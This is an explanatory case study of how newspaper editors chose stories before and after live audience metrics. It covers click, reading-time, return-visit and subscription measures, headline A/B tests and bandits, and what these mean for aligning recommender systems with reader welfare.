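# Editorial judgement and engagement metrics in newsrooms: a case study for aligning recommender systems with reader welfare

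## How did editors choose the news, and what changed when they could count clicks?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a user by computed scores. Social media feeds, streaming services and many news apps use one. Most recommenders learn from what people click, how long they stay and what they share with friends. This behaviour is only a rough sign of what is good for people. Researchers use the term "recommender alignment" for the effort to make these systems serve the interests of users and society.

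News organisations faced a similar problem when people still chose the stories. For most of the twentieth century, editors relied on professional judgement and learned only slowly and roughly what readers thought of their choices. From about 2008, many editors began to see live click counts. Researchers have since studied how those counts affected headlines, coverage and pay.

### The editor at the gate

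A newspaper has to leave out most of the news. Media scholars use the word gatekeeping for the work of deciding which stories reach readers and how prominently. The image of gates along a channel comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, and the classic case is David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950). White persuaded the wire editor of a morning paper in an industrial Midwestern city to keep every news agency dispatch that reached his desk during one week of February 1949. "Mr. Gates", as White called him, had worked in the trade for about 25 years and filled the front page of a paper that went to about 30,000 households. At one o'clock each morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the rejected dispatches and wrote on each one why he had turned it down.

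He had used about a tenth of what came in. Some of his notes on the rest were blunt, such as "He's too Red" and "B.S.", which he wrote eighteen times. When White asked about his prejudices, he admitted to disliking President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer. White concluded that news selection is highly subjective, but his tally also allows a more practical explanation. Of roughly 1,330 reasons for rejection, only 423 were that the event was not worth reporting. Most of the others concerned lack of space or waiting for a later version of the story. A dispatch with a good chance of making the front page at half past seven could be left out at eleven because the page was full.

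One man's week proves little about editors in general. But in 1956 Walter Gieber studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies. White reported in a later preface that Gieber found them even more passive, and that they did not critically examine the incoming copy and had no real perception of their audience.

### Lists of news values

Editors who discard nine stories in ten need some sense of what is worth keeping. The criteria they use, stated or tacit, are news values. Many later lists start from Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, who wanted to know how events abroad become news at home. They compared the world to a din of radio stations and asked which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial. The comparison gave them eight factors. An event is likelier to become news if:

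- it unfolds within the publication's own cycle;
- it is large;
- it has one clear meaning;
- it is culturally familiar or relevant to the audience;
- it fits what people expect or want;
- it is nonetheless surprising within those bounds;
- it is in the news already;
- it balances the rest of the page.

Galtung and Ruge added four factors that they thought depended on culture: elite nations, elite people, events with an individual to credit or blame, and bad outcomes. The first factor on their full list, frequency, explains a lot. A murder fits between two issues of a daily paper, whereas a dam under construction goes unnoticed for years until the day it opens. They conceded that a proper test would mean observing journalists at work, and that they had no such data.

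In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) used their 2001 list of ten news values to code 711 lead stories printed in ten British newspapers in November 2014. Bad news appeared in 442 of them, surprise in 345, entertainment in 332 and powerful people or institutions in 216. Their revised list has fifteen values: exclusivity, bad news, conflict, surprise, audio-visuals, shareability, entertainment, drama, follow-up, the power elite, relevance, magnitude, celebrity, good news and the news organisation's own agenda.

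Shareability means that staff think a story is likely to draw shares and comments online. It is a forecast of what readers will do, whereas most of the other news values describe the event or the material. Harcup and O'Neill also coded 25 of the year's most shared British stories, a crude sample, and found entertainment in 17 and the power elite in three.

Harcup and O'Neill coded what the papers printed and had no box of rejected stories like Mr. Gates's, so lists like these can't show whether the discarded stories had the same qualities. Both researchers accept that luck, deadlines and money matter too, and that journalists often answer "It just is!" when asked why something is news.

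### Readers at a distance

Editors could do all this without knowing much about readers. In *Deciding What's News* (1979), the sociologist Herbert Gans describes his study of the evening news at CBS and NBC and the magazines *Newsweek* and *Time*. He found that the journalists wrote and filmed for their superiors and themselves, assuming that what interested them would interest everyone else. One top producer, with some twenty million viewers, told him, "I can't know, so I can't care." Gans was surprised, because he had expected employees of commercial firms to keep the audience in mind.

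Newsrooms had information about their audiences. *Time* received about 60,000 letters in 1977, but journalists dismissed most of their mail as unrepresentative, with some justification, since letter writers were more conservative than the audience at large. Top editors and producers followed circulation and ratings but only glanced at audience studies, which the rest of the staff never saw. Many journalists disliked statistics. They also doubted that research on recurring patterns could help with tomorrow's story, and they distrusted findings from business departments or from researchers who reported to corporate executives. Above all, they did not want outsiders questioning their judgement.

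Gans describes a meeting where network researchers reported how a sample of viewers had rated a set of news films. The viewers liked the films that the journalists considered poor and disliked the "good stories". They had judged the films by topic, preferring subjects that touched their own lives to important national and international affairs. The journalists missed this because they were focused on judging the films as films. They believed that a professional should give the audience what it needs rather than what it wants.

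The editors did pay some attention to sales. Newsstand purchases made up only about 5 percent of the magazines' paid circulation, but editors checked them every week for a hint of what interested readers. They knew that covers about sex sold best, and they ran one every three or four years. Their guesses about how the next cover would sell were wrong about half the time.

Journalists' hostility to audience research had begun to soften by 1978, when NBC's researchers seemed to have won their trust, partly by giving up studies that cast doubt on news judgement. Columbia Journalism Review's *How journalists imagine their readers* summarises a much later case study, which found that reporters were more open to learning about their audience but still pictured it much as Gans's generation had.

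### What a dashboard shows

The older figures were coarse as well as slow. The annual surveys that Gans drew on recorded whether people said they had "looked at" a magazine or programme, but could not establish which parts they had read or watched. Circulation figures covered whole issues, so editors could not learn from them how many people had read a particular story.

A dashboard is software that shows newsroom staff audience metrics (counts of reader behaviour such as page views, reading time and shares), often live. Chartbeat sells publishers a dashboard that shows the number of "concurrents", the sessions open on the site at that moment, in the top corner. A constantly changing list of the site's busiest stories appears below it. Staff can sort the list by engaged time (the average number of seconds visitors spend actively scrolling, clicking or typing on a page) or by recirculation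 (the share of open sessions that arrived from another article on the same site). They can also filter by section, author, location and how often a visitor comes back. A grey line shows the same day last week for comparison.

The Guardian's own tool, Ophan, grew out of an internal hack day in 2012. A visit to a page appears on a journalist's graph within 10 to 15 seconds, according to Tech Monitor. To measure attention, Ophan starts a five-second timer each time a reader moves the mouse, scrolls or clicks with the page in the foreground, one of its creators told The Next Web (2015). It also records whether the Guardian promoted a story on its homepage or social media accounts, down to the exact post. This is useful because a story with few readers may have bored people, or they may never have seen it. By the end of 2015, more than a thousand Guardian employees a month were using the tool,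 according to the Reuters Institute's *Editorial Analytics* (2016).

Speed matters because staff can act on what they see. Chris Moran, the Guardian's audience editor, told a conference that metrics matter in a newsroom "because we can do something about them," according to *Data-informed*, an article on the trade site Journalism.co.uk. An editor with Ophan can rewrite a headline or move a story up the page and see how traffic changes, whereas a magazine editor in 1975 saw a cover's sales when it was too late to change it.

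The usual measure for such changes is click-through rate, the share of an item's displays that lead to a click. If a site shows a headline 1,000 times and 30 people click, the rate is 3 percent. An A/B test, which randomly shows people different versions and compares what they do, is a cleaner way to compare two headlines than watching the graph. Traffic might have risen at noon anyway, and random assignment separates that rise from the headline's effect.

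Caitlin Petre observed Chartbeat and its customers for *The Candy and Vegetables of Metrics*, part of a 2015 Tow Center study. Engaged time helped Chartbeat win journalists' respect, but many writers and editors at the online publisher Gawker largely ignored it. They watched the dial showing concurrent visitors, which looks like a speedometer and moves constantly.

### How a recommender chooses

A dashboard leaves a person to read the number and decide, whereas a recommender turns the number into a decision automatically. One example is the code that the social network X published in January 2026 for its "For You" feed, which follows a fairly typical order of steps.

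1. **Collect candidates.** The system X describes gathers posts from accounts the user follows, and others from across the platform that resemble what the user has responded to before. It discards duplicates, old posts and blocked authors.
2. **Score them.** A model predicts how likely this user is to take each of more than 15 actions on a post, and the system adds the predictions up with a weight for each, as Wallaroo Media's *The X Algorithm Explained* (2026) sets out.
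3. **Order them** by score and keep the top ones.
4. **Apply final rules,** in X's case a last check on whether each post may be shown.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights in the second step. Suppose a feed counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. If a user has a 5 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, A scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. If post B has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, it scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A ranks higher, although the user is twice as likely to like B. Someone chose those weights, which shape the feed roughly as news values shaped Mr. Gates's selection of stories.

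### Clicks, readers and the public

Engagement is reader behaviour, such as likes, replies, clicks and reading time, that a publisher or platform records and treats as a sign of value. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, stress that companies choose these signals because they are thought to correlate with value, and that none matches it fully. Engagement is therefore a proxy, something measurable used in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

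Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to track its goal less well once people or machines optimize it. For example, test scores become a worse measure of what pupils know once teachers start teaching to the test. Similarly, click-through rate is a fair guide to interest in a story when headlines just describe it, but a poorer one when editors write headlines to raise the rate.

The proxy could stand for at least two different goals, which people arguing about news often confuse. Reader welfare is how far what readers are shown serves their own interests, as they would judge them on reflection. The public interest is the good of society as a whole, such as an informed electorate. Mr. Gates thought readers were entitled to both news that pleases them and news that informs them. Gans's journalists spoke of what the audience needs, which in practice mostly meant national affairs, yet Gans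 observed that many people could carry on their lives without national news. A long report on a budget committee may do nothing for the person who reads it and still help voters hold a government to account. A tired reader who wanted ten minutes' escape has quite possibly been well served by celebrity gossip, though it may do nothing for voters. Click data don't distinguish between these two kinds of benefit.

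Newsrooms are a good place to study how editorial judgement and engagement metrics diverge, because they had a working standard of quality before the metrics arrived. Outsiders could also observe them. Gans sat with editors before there were dashboards, Petre did so afterwards, and anyone can compare what a paper promotes with what its readers click. Large platforms provide much less evidence. Stray and colleagues, several of whom work at such companies, note that there is little public documentation of how platforms build values into their recommenders.

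The comparison between editors and recommender systems has limits. An editor chooses among stories that professionals produced, often for a front page that everyone shares, and has colleagues who will disapprove of a sensational cover, whereas a platform's recommender selects from strangers' posts, separately for each user, and at a far larger scale than any newsroom. The editors' standard also never measured reader welfare, since editors barely knew their readers. A newsroom that moves away from its editors' preferences towards what readers click may therefore be getting worse or correcting an old mistake.

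## What do clicks, reading time and subscriptions reveal about readers' interests?

Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer (2018), in *What clicks actually mean*, tested whether a most-read list topped by celebrity gossip means that readers care more about gossip than about politics. They watched 56 people browse the news and asked what clicking and not clicking meant to them. They identified 30 considerations behind these choices and sorted them into cognitive, affective and pragmatic ones. Roughly, these concern what people think about a story, how it makes them feel, and whether opening it suits them at that moment.

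People clicked on stories that happened nearby or that would give them something to talk about, according to the American Press Institute's *Why we click on news stories*. Some of these reasons resemble the old lists of news values. Non-clicks are harder to interpret, because people also skip stories that interest them. A headline such as "Central bank holds rates" may contain everything an interested reader wanted to know. Someone who follows a war closely may have read the same facts an hour ago, or may find them too upsetting to read at breakfast. In each case the site records a display without a click, as it does for a reader with no interest in the story.

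Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer conclude that clicks are a flawed way to estimate people's news interests, even roughly. Their close study of 56 people in the Netherlands can show that people have reasons for not clicking on news that interests them, but not how common each reason is, so nobody can use it to correct a most-read list. It still weakens the inference from "few people clicked on politics" to "few people care about politics". Politics may get fewer clicks than gossip partly because political headlines tend to give the news away, while gossip headlines tend to withhold it.

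### Position and popularity

Clicks also depend on a story's position and how popular it appears to be. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 204 Americans to choose one story from a list of ten on each of four topics: climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination. Each list contained different outlets' reports of the same event. They shuffled the stories at random and, separately, gave each one a random number of likes and shares.

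If neither position nor the displayed number of likes mattered, a story in any position would have received about 10 percent of the clicks. Stories at the top received 17.8 percent and stories at the bottom 7.8 percent. The gap was larger between stories showing the most likes, which received 21 percent of the clicks, and those showing the fewest, which received 7.2 percent. Positions and like counts were random, so differences in story quality can't explain these gaps. The displayed like counts also predicted clicks better than either position or political leaning alone.

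The sizes of these effects may not carry over to a real news site, because the participants were paid and had to pick exactly one story, and the researchers had exaggerated the differences in like counts to make them obvious. Rank made no significant difference for stories on climate change.

When an editor moves a story to the top of a page, its clicks usually rise, and the editor could easily mistake this for proof of reader interest. The mistake can compound if software ranks stories by clicks. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get early downloads rose up the list, where they got more. A song's quality was a poor predictor of its popularity, which varied widely between identical runs.

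### How far clicks can mislead: two invented examples

Suppose a site shows two stories to the same 1,000 readers. Eighty click story A, and 30 percent of them find it worthwhile. Fifty click story B, and 80 percent of them find it worthwhile. Story A has the higher click-through rate, 8 percent against 5, but B produces 40 worthwhile reads and A only 24. If the aim is reader welfare, an editor who relied on clicks would promote the wrong story. The site can count clicks, but to learn how many readers found a story worthwhile, it has to ask them or use some other behaviour as a proxy for their answer.

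The second example concerns how much to believe a high click count. Treat a story's click score as the sum of two parts, value and pull. Value is what the story is worth to the people who read it. Pull is everything else that attracts clicks, such as a teasing headline or a place at the top of the page. Suppose that value and pull are independent, have equal variance and follow the usual bell curve. If a story scores 2 points above average in clicks, the best guess is that 1 point comes from value and 1 from pull, because neither is a likelier source of the surplus. In general,

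expected value above average = click score above average × (covariance of value and clicks ÷ variance of clicks),

and here the fraction is 1/2. Clicks remain useful under these assumptions, since a story with more of them probably has more value. It just has half as much extra value as its click score suggests.

Pull and value would be negatively correlated if solid reports tended to carry dull headlines and thin ones catchy headlines. If the variances are still equal, the best guess remains 1 point, because the covariance and the variance in the formula shrink by the same factor. But the guess becomes less reliable. The correlation between clicks and value is 0.71 when pull and value are uncorrelated, 0.5 when they correlate at –0.5, and 0.32 when they correlate at –0.8.

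Higher clicks predict lower value only if pull also varies more than value does. If the correlation between pull and value is –0.8 and the spread of pull is twice that of value, a story 2 points above average in clicks is expected to be two-thirds of a point below average in value. Competition for clicks could gradually create this situation in newsrooms, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. An editor can rewrite a headline in a minute but can't improve the reporting that fast, so the competition will probably increase the variation in pull first.

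### When people read more than they want to

Long visits can mislead a platform about what its users like, although they seem to be better evidence than clicks. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this can happen even when the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl. Refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the chips away.

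In their model each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self holds the person's actual preferences. The user works through a stream of items, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **Value (v)** is the average worth of an item to the reflective self, as long as it is still interested.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
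- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants to go on.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then takes the next item automatically.

At first the user reads with the reflective self's approval. This lasts for 1/(1 – q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v – W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The overrun lasts p/(1 – p) items on average and each one costs W, the value of the time lost. Adding the two phases gives

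expected items read = 1/(1 – q) + p/(1 – p)

expected welfare = (v – W)/(1 – q) – pW/(1 – p).

The reflective self can foresee this, so the user doesn't visit if expected welfare is negative. The table applies the formulas to invented cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items read | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
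| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, but one change helped the user and the other harmed them. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will climb steadily until the user suddenly quits.

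Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

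Readers of a news homepage choose among headlines rather than following a single stream, and the researchers extend the model to such choices. More headlines give the reflective self a better chance of finding something good, but they also make it more likely that one will trigger an impulse. If each headline has a 5 percent chance of doing so, a page of ten has about a 40 percent chance.

The model is purely mathematical and uses no data from any real site. It assumes that people correctly judge how much they will get from a visit, and it leaves out habits. It also puts the reflective self's preferences first, as the idea of reader welfare does, although many readers may have no settled view about spending ten minutes on gossip. Researchers have yet to measure how moreish news is compared with, for instance, short videos. Lerman suspects that recommenders lean towards the impulsive self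 anyway, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones.

### Reading time and completed reads

Publishers also criticise the page view. Janis Kitzhofer, who works on editorial data at Axel Springer, the German publisher of *BILD* and *WELT*, calls page views "so easy to manipulate" in Ebner (2026), *Beyond pageviews*. FT Strategies' *How the Financial Times brought data into the newsroom* adds that a page view shows only that someone intended to read the story, and that counting views disadvantages specialised stories with a small, loyal readership.

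Measuring attention time gives little weight to clicks from readers who leave at once. Ebner reports that the Times of London has an in-house tool, TED, that ranks stories by the minutes subscribers spend on them. A misleading headline gains little under such a ranking, but a long article can accumulate more minutes than a short one, so a writer could pad. Reading time is also ambiguous. A clear explanation that answers a question in 40 seconds will rank below a muddled one that takes four minutes, the same problem that arises with instructional videos.

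The Financial Times adjusts for length with a measure it calls Quality Reads, the percentage of page views in which someone reads at least half of the article. Because the newspaper can't observe reading directly, it estimates the figure from time on page, scroll depth and how subscribers treat similar articles, according to One Man & His Blog's *How the Financial Times measures quality reads* (2019). Padding an article no longer helps much, because readers then need more time to get through half of it.

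In INMA's *FT shares lessons about combining the newsroom + business*, Renée Kaplan of the Financial Times explains that the measure is based on the assumption that someone who has read half a story got value from it. That assumption can be wrong, because people finish gossip they later regret reading and leave a news report after two paragraphs once they have the fact they came for. A percentage can also make a story look successful when hardly anyone opened it. If 90 percent of 200 visitors finish one story and 60 percent of 20,000 finish another, the first has the higher rate but only 180 completed reads, compared with 12,000 for the second. The Financial Times designed the measure to be used alongside page views. Multiplying the two repeats the calculation for stories A and B, except that it counts people who read half the story instead of people who found it worthwhile.

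### Coming back

One article can lead a reader to open another on impulse, but returning the next day usually takes a fresh decision. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self makes that decision, so they suggest tracking how many people visit as well as how long they stay. If sessions grow longer while fewer people come, readers are probably staying more out of impulse than because they value the content.

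The Financial Times has scored its readers since 2014. The score combines the days since a person's last visit, the number of visits and the number of pages read over a 90-day period, according to WAN-IFRA's *Testing metrics products FT uses data to ace the subscription game* (2023). Editors couldn't use a score for a person to judge an article, which was one reason the FT developed Quality Reads. FT Strategies' *Data in the newsroom in conversation with McKinley Hyden* reports that the two measures correlate. This is mildly reassuring, though both measures record behaviour and could miss the same things.

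The Times has made daily habit the main goal of its whole business. It measures this by the daily return rate, which is daily active users divided by monthly active users, according to Tinworth's (2026) conference notes, *Maximising audience yield*. A hypothetical site with 300,000 users in a month and 90,000 on an average day has a rate of 30 percent. If 100,000 people who used to visit once a month stop coming, the daily average falls only to about 86,700, while the monthly total falls to 200,000. The rate rises to 43 percent, even though a third of the audience has left and nobody is reading more.

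Anna Sbuttoni, deputy head of digital at The Times, says the goal "incentivises quality". Tobitt (2026) reports in *Times ‘fewer, better stories’ strategy leads to run of audience growth* that the paper cut its output by about a quarter, to 150 stories a day, and then had three record months of traffic, with digital subscribers up 7 percent in a year. But it had also moved to a new web address, improved its search listings and stopped publishing in batches, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the new goal.

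Publishers also try to prompt return visits directly. At the conference Tinworth covered, Liz Wynn of the Guardian spoke of "triggering habit". The Guardian and the Times both steer readers towards their apps, and the Times uses push alerts, among other things, to keep in touch with subscribers. In the model, return visits are meaningful because they reflect a considered choice, which a person who opens the app because the phone buzzed has not made.

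Kitzhofer would rather have a user who comes six times a week for five minutes than one who comes once for half an hour. Both spend thirty minutes a week on the news. The frequent visitor is clearly better for the publisher, but may not be better informed or more content.

### Paying

A subscription is stronger evidence of interest than a click, because people subscribe less often and less impulsively. Some publishers credit subscriptions to individual articles. Brooker (2026) reports in *Mail’s interactive storytelling strand Deep Dive drives up to 100 average subs* that the Daily Mail's interactive strand, Deep Dive, brings in up to 100 subscriptions per article on average. Such counts can mislead if they credit only the last article a reader saw before paying, because earlier articles may have persuaded the reader to subscribe.

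A new subscription also reflects what a reader expects from it, before they have used it much. Japan's Asahi Shimbun had strong sign-up numbers but kept losing subscribers. *Asahi Shimbun’s digital scoring system helps journalists rethink audiences and content* (Chia, 2026) describes how the newspaper then shifted its attention from winning subscribers to satisfying them. Sign-ups are also easy to increase with promotions. Whereby.us, which ran local newsletters in the United States, used giveaways and referral campaigns to promote them. Growth accelerated, but the American Press Institute reports that the new subscribers contributed less to the product than the company had hoped.

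Retention, the share of subscribers who stay, is a better guide because those subscribers have had time to judge. It can still rise for reasons unrelated to the journalism. The Times lets each subscriber share up to three free accounts with friends and family, which Tobitt describes as a barrier to cancelling. Subscribers may well value those accounts, but if someone keeps paying so that a sister can do the crossword, that isn't evidence of what they think of the news coverage.

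### Combined scores

Many publishers now combine several measures because a trick that inflates one may lower another. Padding an article, for example, adds reading time but means fewer readers finish it. Asahi's 100-point score, introduced in 2022, includes the completion rate, the number of times readers save the article, the share of readers under 40 and page views by paying subscribers. Metro, a British free newspaper, introduced a "golden metric" that combines volume, time spent and interactions such as polls and comments. Sofia Delgado, its former director of audience, told Ebner that a newsroom can't pay attention to every available number, so it is useful to have one that covers most of what it needs.

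A single score is convenient, but it hides the choices behind it, much as the weights in a social media feed do. The share of readers under 40 reflects a goal the newspaper has set itself rather than reader satisfaction, and an article that pensioners love will score lower because of it. A combined score can also be inflated through whichever component is easiest to manipulate. Under Metro's formula, an editor could raise a weak article's score by attaching a poll.

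The Wall Street Journal scores each article separately on subscriber interest, subscriber engagement, reach among valuable new audiences and conversion (turning readers into subscribers), and judges the results against the article's purpose. Kaplan's *Data-informed* described a similar principle at the Financial Times about a decade earlier, that success depends on the type of story, its audience and the day's news. An investigation that wins no subscribers can still count as a success under this approach. The approach works only if someone states the article's aim before the results are in, because afterwards it is easy to find an aim that the article happened to meet.

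Asahi uses its score to choose stories for newsletters. It reports that engagement among paying subscribers rose 18 percent in a year and that the cancellation rate fell 10 percent over two years. Chia's account includes no comparison group. Asahi had also surveyed subscribers and reorganised its newsletters around their needs, and either step might have helped.

### Asking readers

The survey went to 10,000 paying subscribers, and Asahi used the answers to sort readers' needs into categories such as finding information, feeling something or taking action. Surveys have an advantage over every measure of behaviour because newsrooms can use them to ask readers what they thought. In the example of stories A and B, the answers could directly supply the missing percentages.

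People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't, as magazine editors in the 1970s suspected of their letter writers, and some will give the answer that sounds respectable. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose using them to check engagement, which some large platforms could do with the surveys they already run. If changes that lengthen visits also raise satisfaction, engagement is a reasonable guide on that site. If satisfaction falls, the site should rely on engagement less. Sites can also ask people how much time they meant to spend and compare that with how much they did spend. The difference is a poor target by itself, because it would be zero if everybody stayed away.

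Reader satisfaction is evidence about reader welfare, but it doesn't show whether a story served the public interest. Charlottesville Tomorrow, a local newsroom in Virginia, tries to record what happens after its stories appear. According to the Lenfest Institute, its tracker records effects ranging from a person doing something differently, through taking an action, up to "systems change". Such effects are much closer than satisfaction to the reasons people give for having journalism. But staff have to judge whether the story caused the change, and they may not be able to tell until months after it has left the homepage.

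### The business model behind the number

Revenue as well as accuracy affects which of these measures publishers choose. Kitzhofer says page views became entrenched at Axel Springer because they turn into advertising money immediately, whereas it is hard to put a price on a return visit. A thousand strangers who each open one page are valuable to a site funded by advertising, but a subscription paper earns more from a few readers who stay. Nash's *8 key takeaways on metrics for newsrooms* reports an undated poll at a webinar of INMA, the International News Media Association, in which 36 percent of the audience named digital subscribers as the metric they watched most, 21 percent named return frequency, 15 percent page views and 8 percent time spent.

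Newsrooms with more than one source of income have more than one aim. The Guardian sells advertising and also asks readers for support, and Wynn described having to balance how hard to press visitors to sign in. Nonprofit newsrooms face similar pressure from funders. The audience director of The 19th wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that many funders insisted on page views, visitors and engaged time, even though these metrics did not accurately reflect how the newsroom was reaching people.

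Publishers' recent move away from page views has followed changes in revenue and traffic. An INMA report on 14 publishers, including The New York Times and Aftenposten, found that they were putting "value over volume", according to Press Portal's *Inma Releases Beyond The Dashboard* (2025). In *Hearst starts with 'why' as journalists asked to produce fewer articles*, Tobitt (2026) linked a wider shift towards quality over quantity with Google's AI changes, which had reduced the number of readers reaching publishers. But MediaPost's *News Industry Has A Strategy Gap, AI Gap* (2026) observed that newsroom leaders want stronger relationships with their audiences, while their production systems still seem built for the homepage traffic of 2012.

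In most of these accounts, "value" means value to the publisher. Subscriptions tie that value more closely to readers' interests than advertising does, because dissatisfied readers can cancel. But subscriptions give a newspaper little financial reason to count people who need its reporting and can't pay for it. Horiuchi acknowledges that Asahi's score has this gap, since it mainly measures how satisfied paying subscribers are, and says the newspaper is working to include everyone else.

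## What happens when headlines are chosen by clicks?

Headline testing is the simplest form of optimization in a newsroom, because the story stays the same and only the headline changes. It uses A/B tests, so a story's position and the time of day distort the results much less than they distort ordinary click counts.

### Test, then roll out

Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, describe the usual procedure:

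1. A writer or editor produces several headlines for a story, often between two and five.
2. The software shows each visitor one of them at random, usually on the homepage.
3. It counts displays and clicks, often until one headline leads by more than chance would easily explain.
4. Either the software then shows the winner to everyone, or staff see the result and decide.

The New York Post, for example, tested five headlines on a story about pornography, including "Is watching porn harmful to your health?" and "This is what porn does to your brain".

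Yahoo tested headlines on its front page by showing each version equally often for the first hour, then using the one with the highest click-through rate for the rest of the story's run. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out two drawbacks in *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing*. News gets much of its attention while it is fresh, and the first hour accounted for 24 percent of all displays. Headlines' click-through rates also changed after the test, by 12 percent on average.

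The first drawback is that splitting displays equally between two headlines loses clicks. Suppose the headlines have true click-through rates of 3 and 2 percent, and the site displays the story 10,000 times in the first hour. An equal split produces 250 clicks, whereas the 3 percent headline alone would have produced 300.

### Bandits

A bandit is an algorithm that shifts traffic towards the best-performing options while it is still testing them. Mao and colleagues designed one for Yahoo using Thompson sampling. At the start, the algorithm treats every possible click-through rate as equally likely for each headline. For each visitor, it draws one rate at random from each headline's probability distribution and displays the headline with the highest draw. It updates the distributions every five minutes with the latest clicks. After *s* clicks and *f* displays without a click, a headline's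 distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), which narrows as evidence accumulates.

In the example above, 100 displays of each headline might bring 3 clicks for one and 2 for the other. With so few clicks, the weaker headline would still win about a third of the draws. After 1,000 displays of each, with 30 clicks and 20, it would win only about 8 percent. The algorithm stops after 48 hours, when nearly all stories have had most of their readers.

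Mao and colleagues report that the bandit produced 3.69 percent more clicks than Yahoo's existing procedure. The figure comes from a simulation that used three days of real traffic but generated clicks from each headline's first-hour click rate. Most of the gain came in the first hour, when clicks rose by 13.54 percent. Afterwards the gain was 1 percent, because the one-hour test already found the right headline 97 percent of the time.

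Newsrooms can also test headlines with less traffic by starting from a prediction. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used a small language model to predict each headline's click-through rate and fed the predictions to a bandit algorithm as if they were earlier test results. In simulations, this beat test-then-roll-out by 8 to 9 percent when traffic was limited and by 4 to 5 percent when there was more.

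These refinements find the most-clicked headline sooner, which helps readers only if it is also a good headline. The Yahoo bandit cut displays of "sub-optimal" headlines, meaning less-clicked ones, by 72 percent. If the most-clicked version is misleading, a faster algorithm shows it to more people.

### What won at Upworthy

The best public record of which headlines get the most clicks comes from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 that packaged stories to spread on social media. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story before choosing a few to test. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 of the site's tests from 2013 to 2015. In one test that Ye and colleagues reproduce, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks from 2,675 displays. A headline that presented Yoko Ono as the only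 obstacle to "Catastrophic Gas Fracking" drew 34 from 2,734, more than twice the rate.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) examined whether negative wording attracts clicks, using 22,743 of the tests, with about 105,000 variants. After filtering, the researchers compared 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests, counting positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

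These are relative changes. The average click-through rate was 1.39 percent, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42 percent, which is about three extra clicks per 10,000 displays. Upworthy's editors could hardly have noticed this. A typical headline in a test got around 3,100 displays, which means about 43 clicks at the average rate. A negative word would add one click to that, while chance routinely moves the count by six or seven. Researchers could detect the effect only by pooling thousands of tests.

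The same arithmetic casts doubt on many of the site's individual winners. If four headlines were equally good, the luckiest would still get about 50 clicks and look like a success. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a headline that draws 10 percent more clicks would take about 110,000 displays of each version. Ye and colleagues note that Upworthy never calculated in advance how much traffic its tests needed. Similar problems affect tests of web design. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) describes eight large replications, all of which found much smaller effects than the earlier tests had found. Only two effects were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

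Robertson and colleagues predicted that anger, fear and sadness in headlines would each attract clicks. Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023) reports that sadness increased clicks, fear reduced them, and anger had no clear effect.

Language about group identity seems to attract more clicks than negative language. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3 percent, group identity language alone by 5.9 percent, and the two together by 9.9 percent, close to the sum. Negativity about out-groups (groups the audience does not belong to) raised clicks by 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for negativity about the audience's own groups. The archive has no information about individual readers,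 so the division into out-groups and own groups depends on assumptions about Upworthy's audience.

### A fault in the archive

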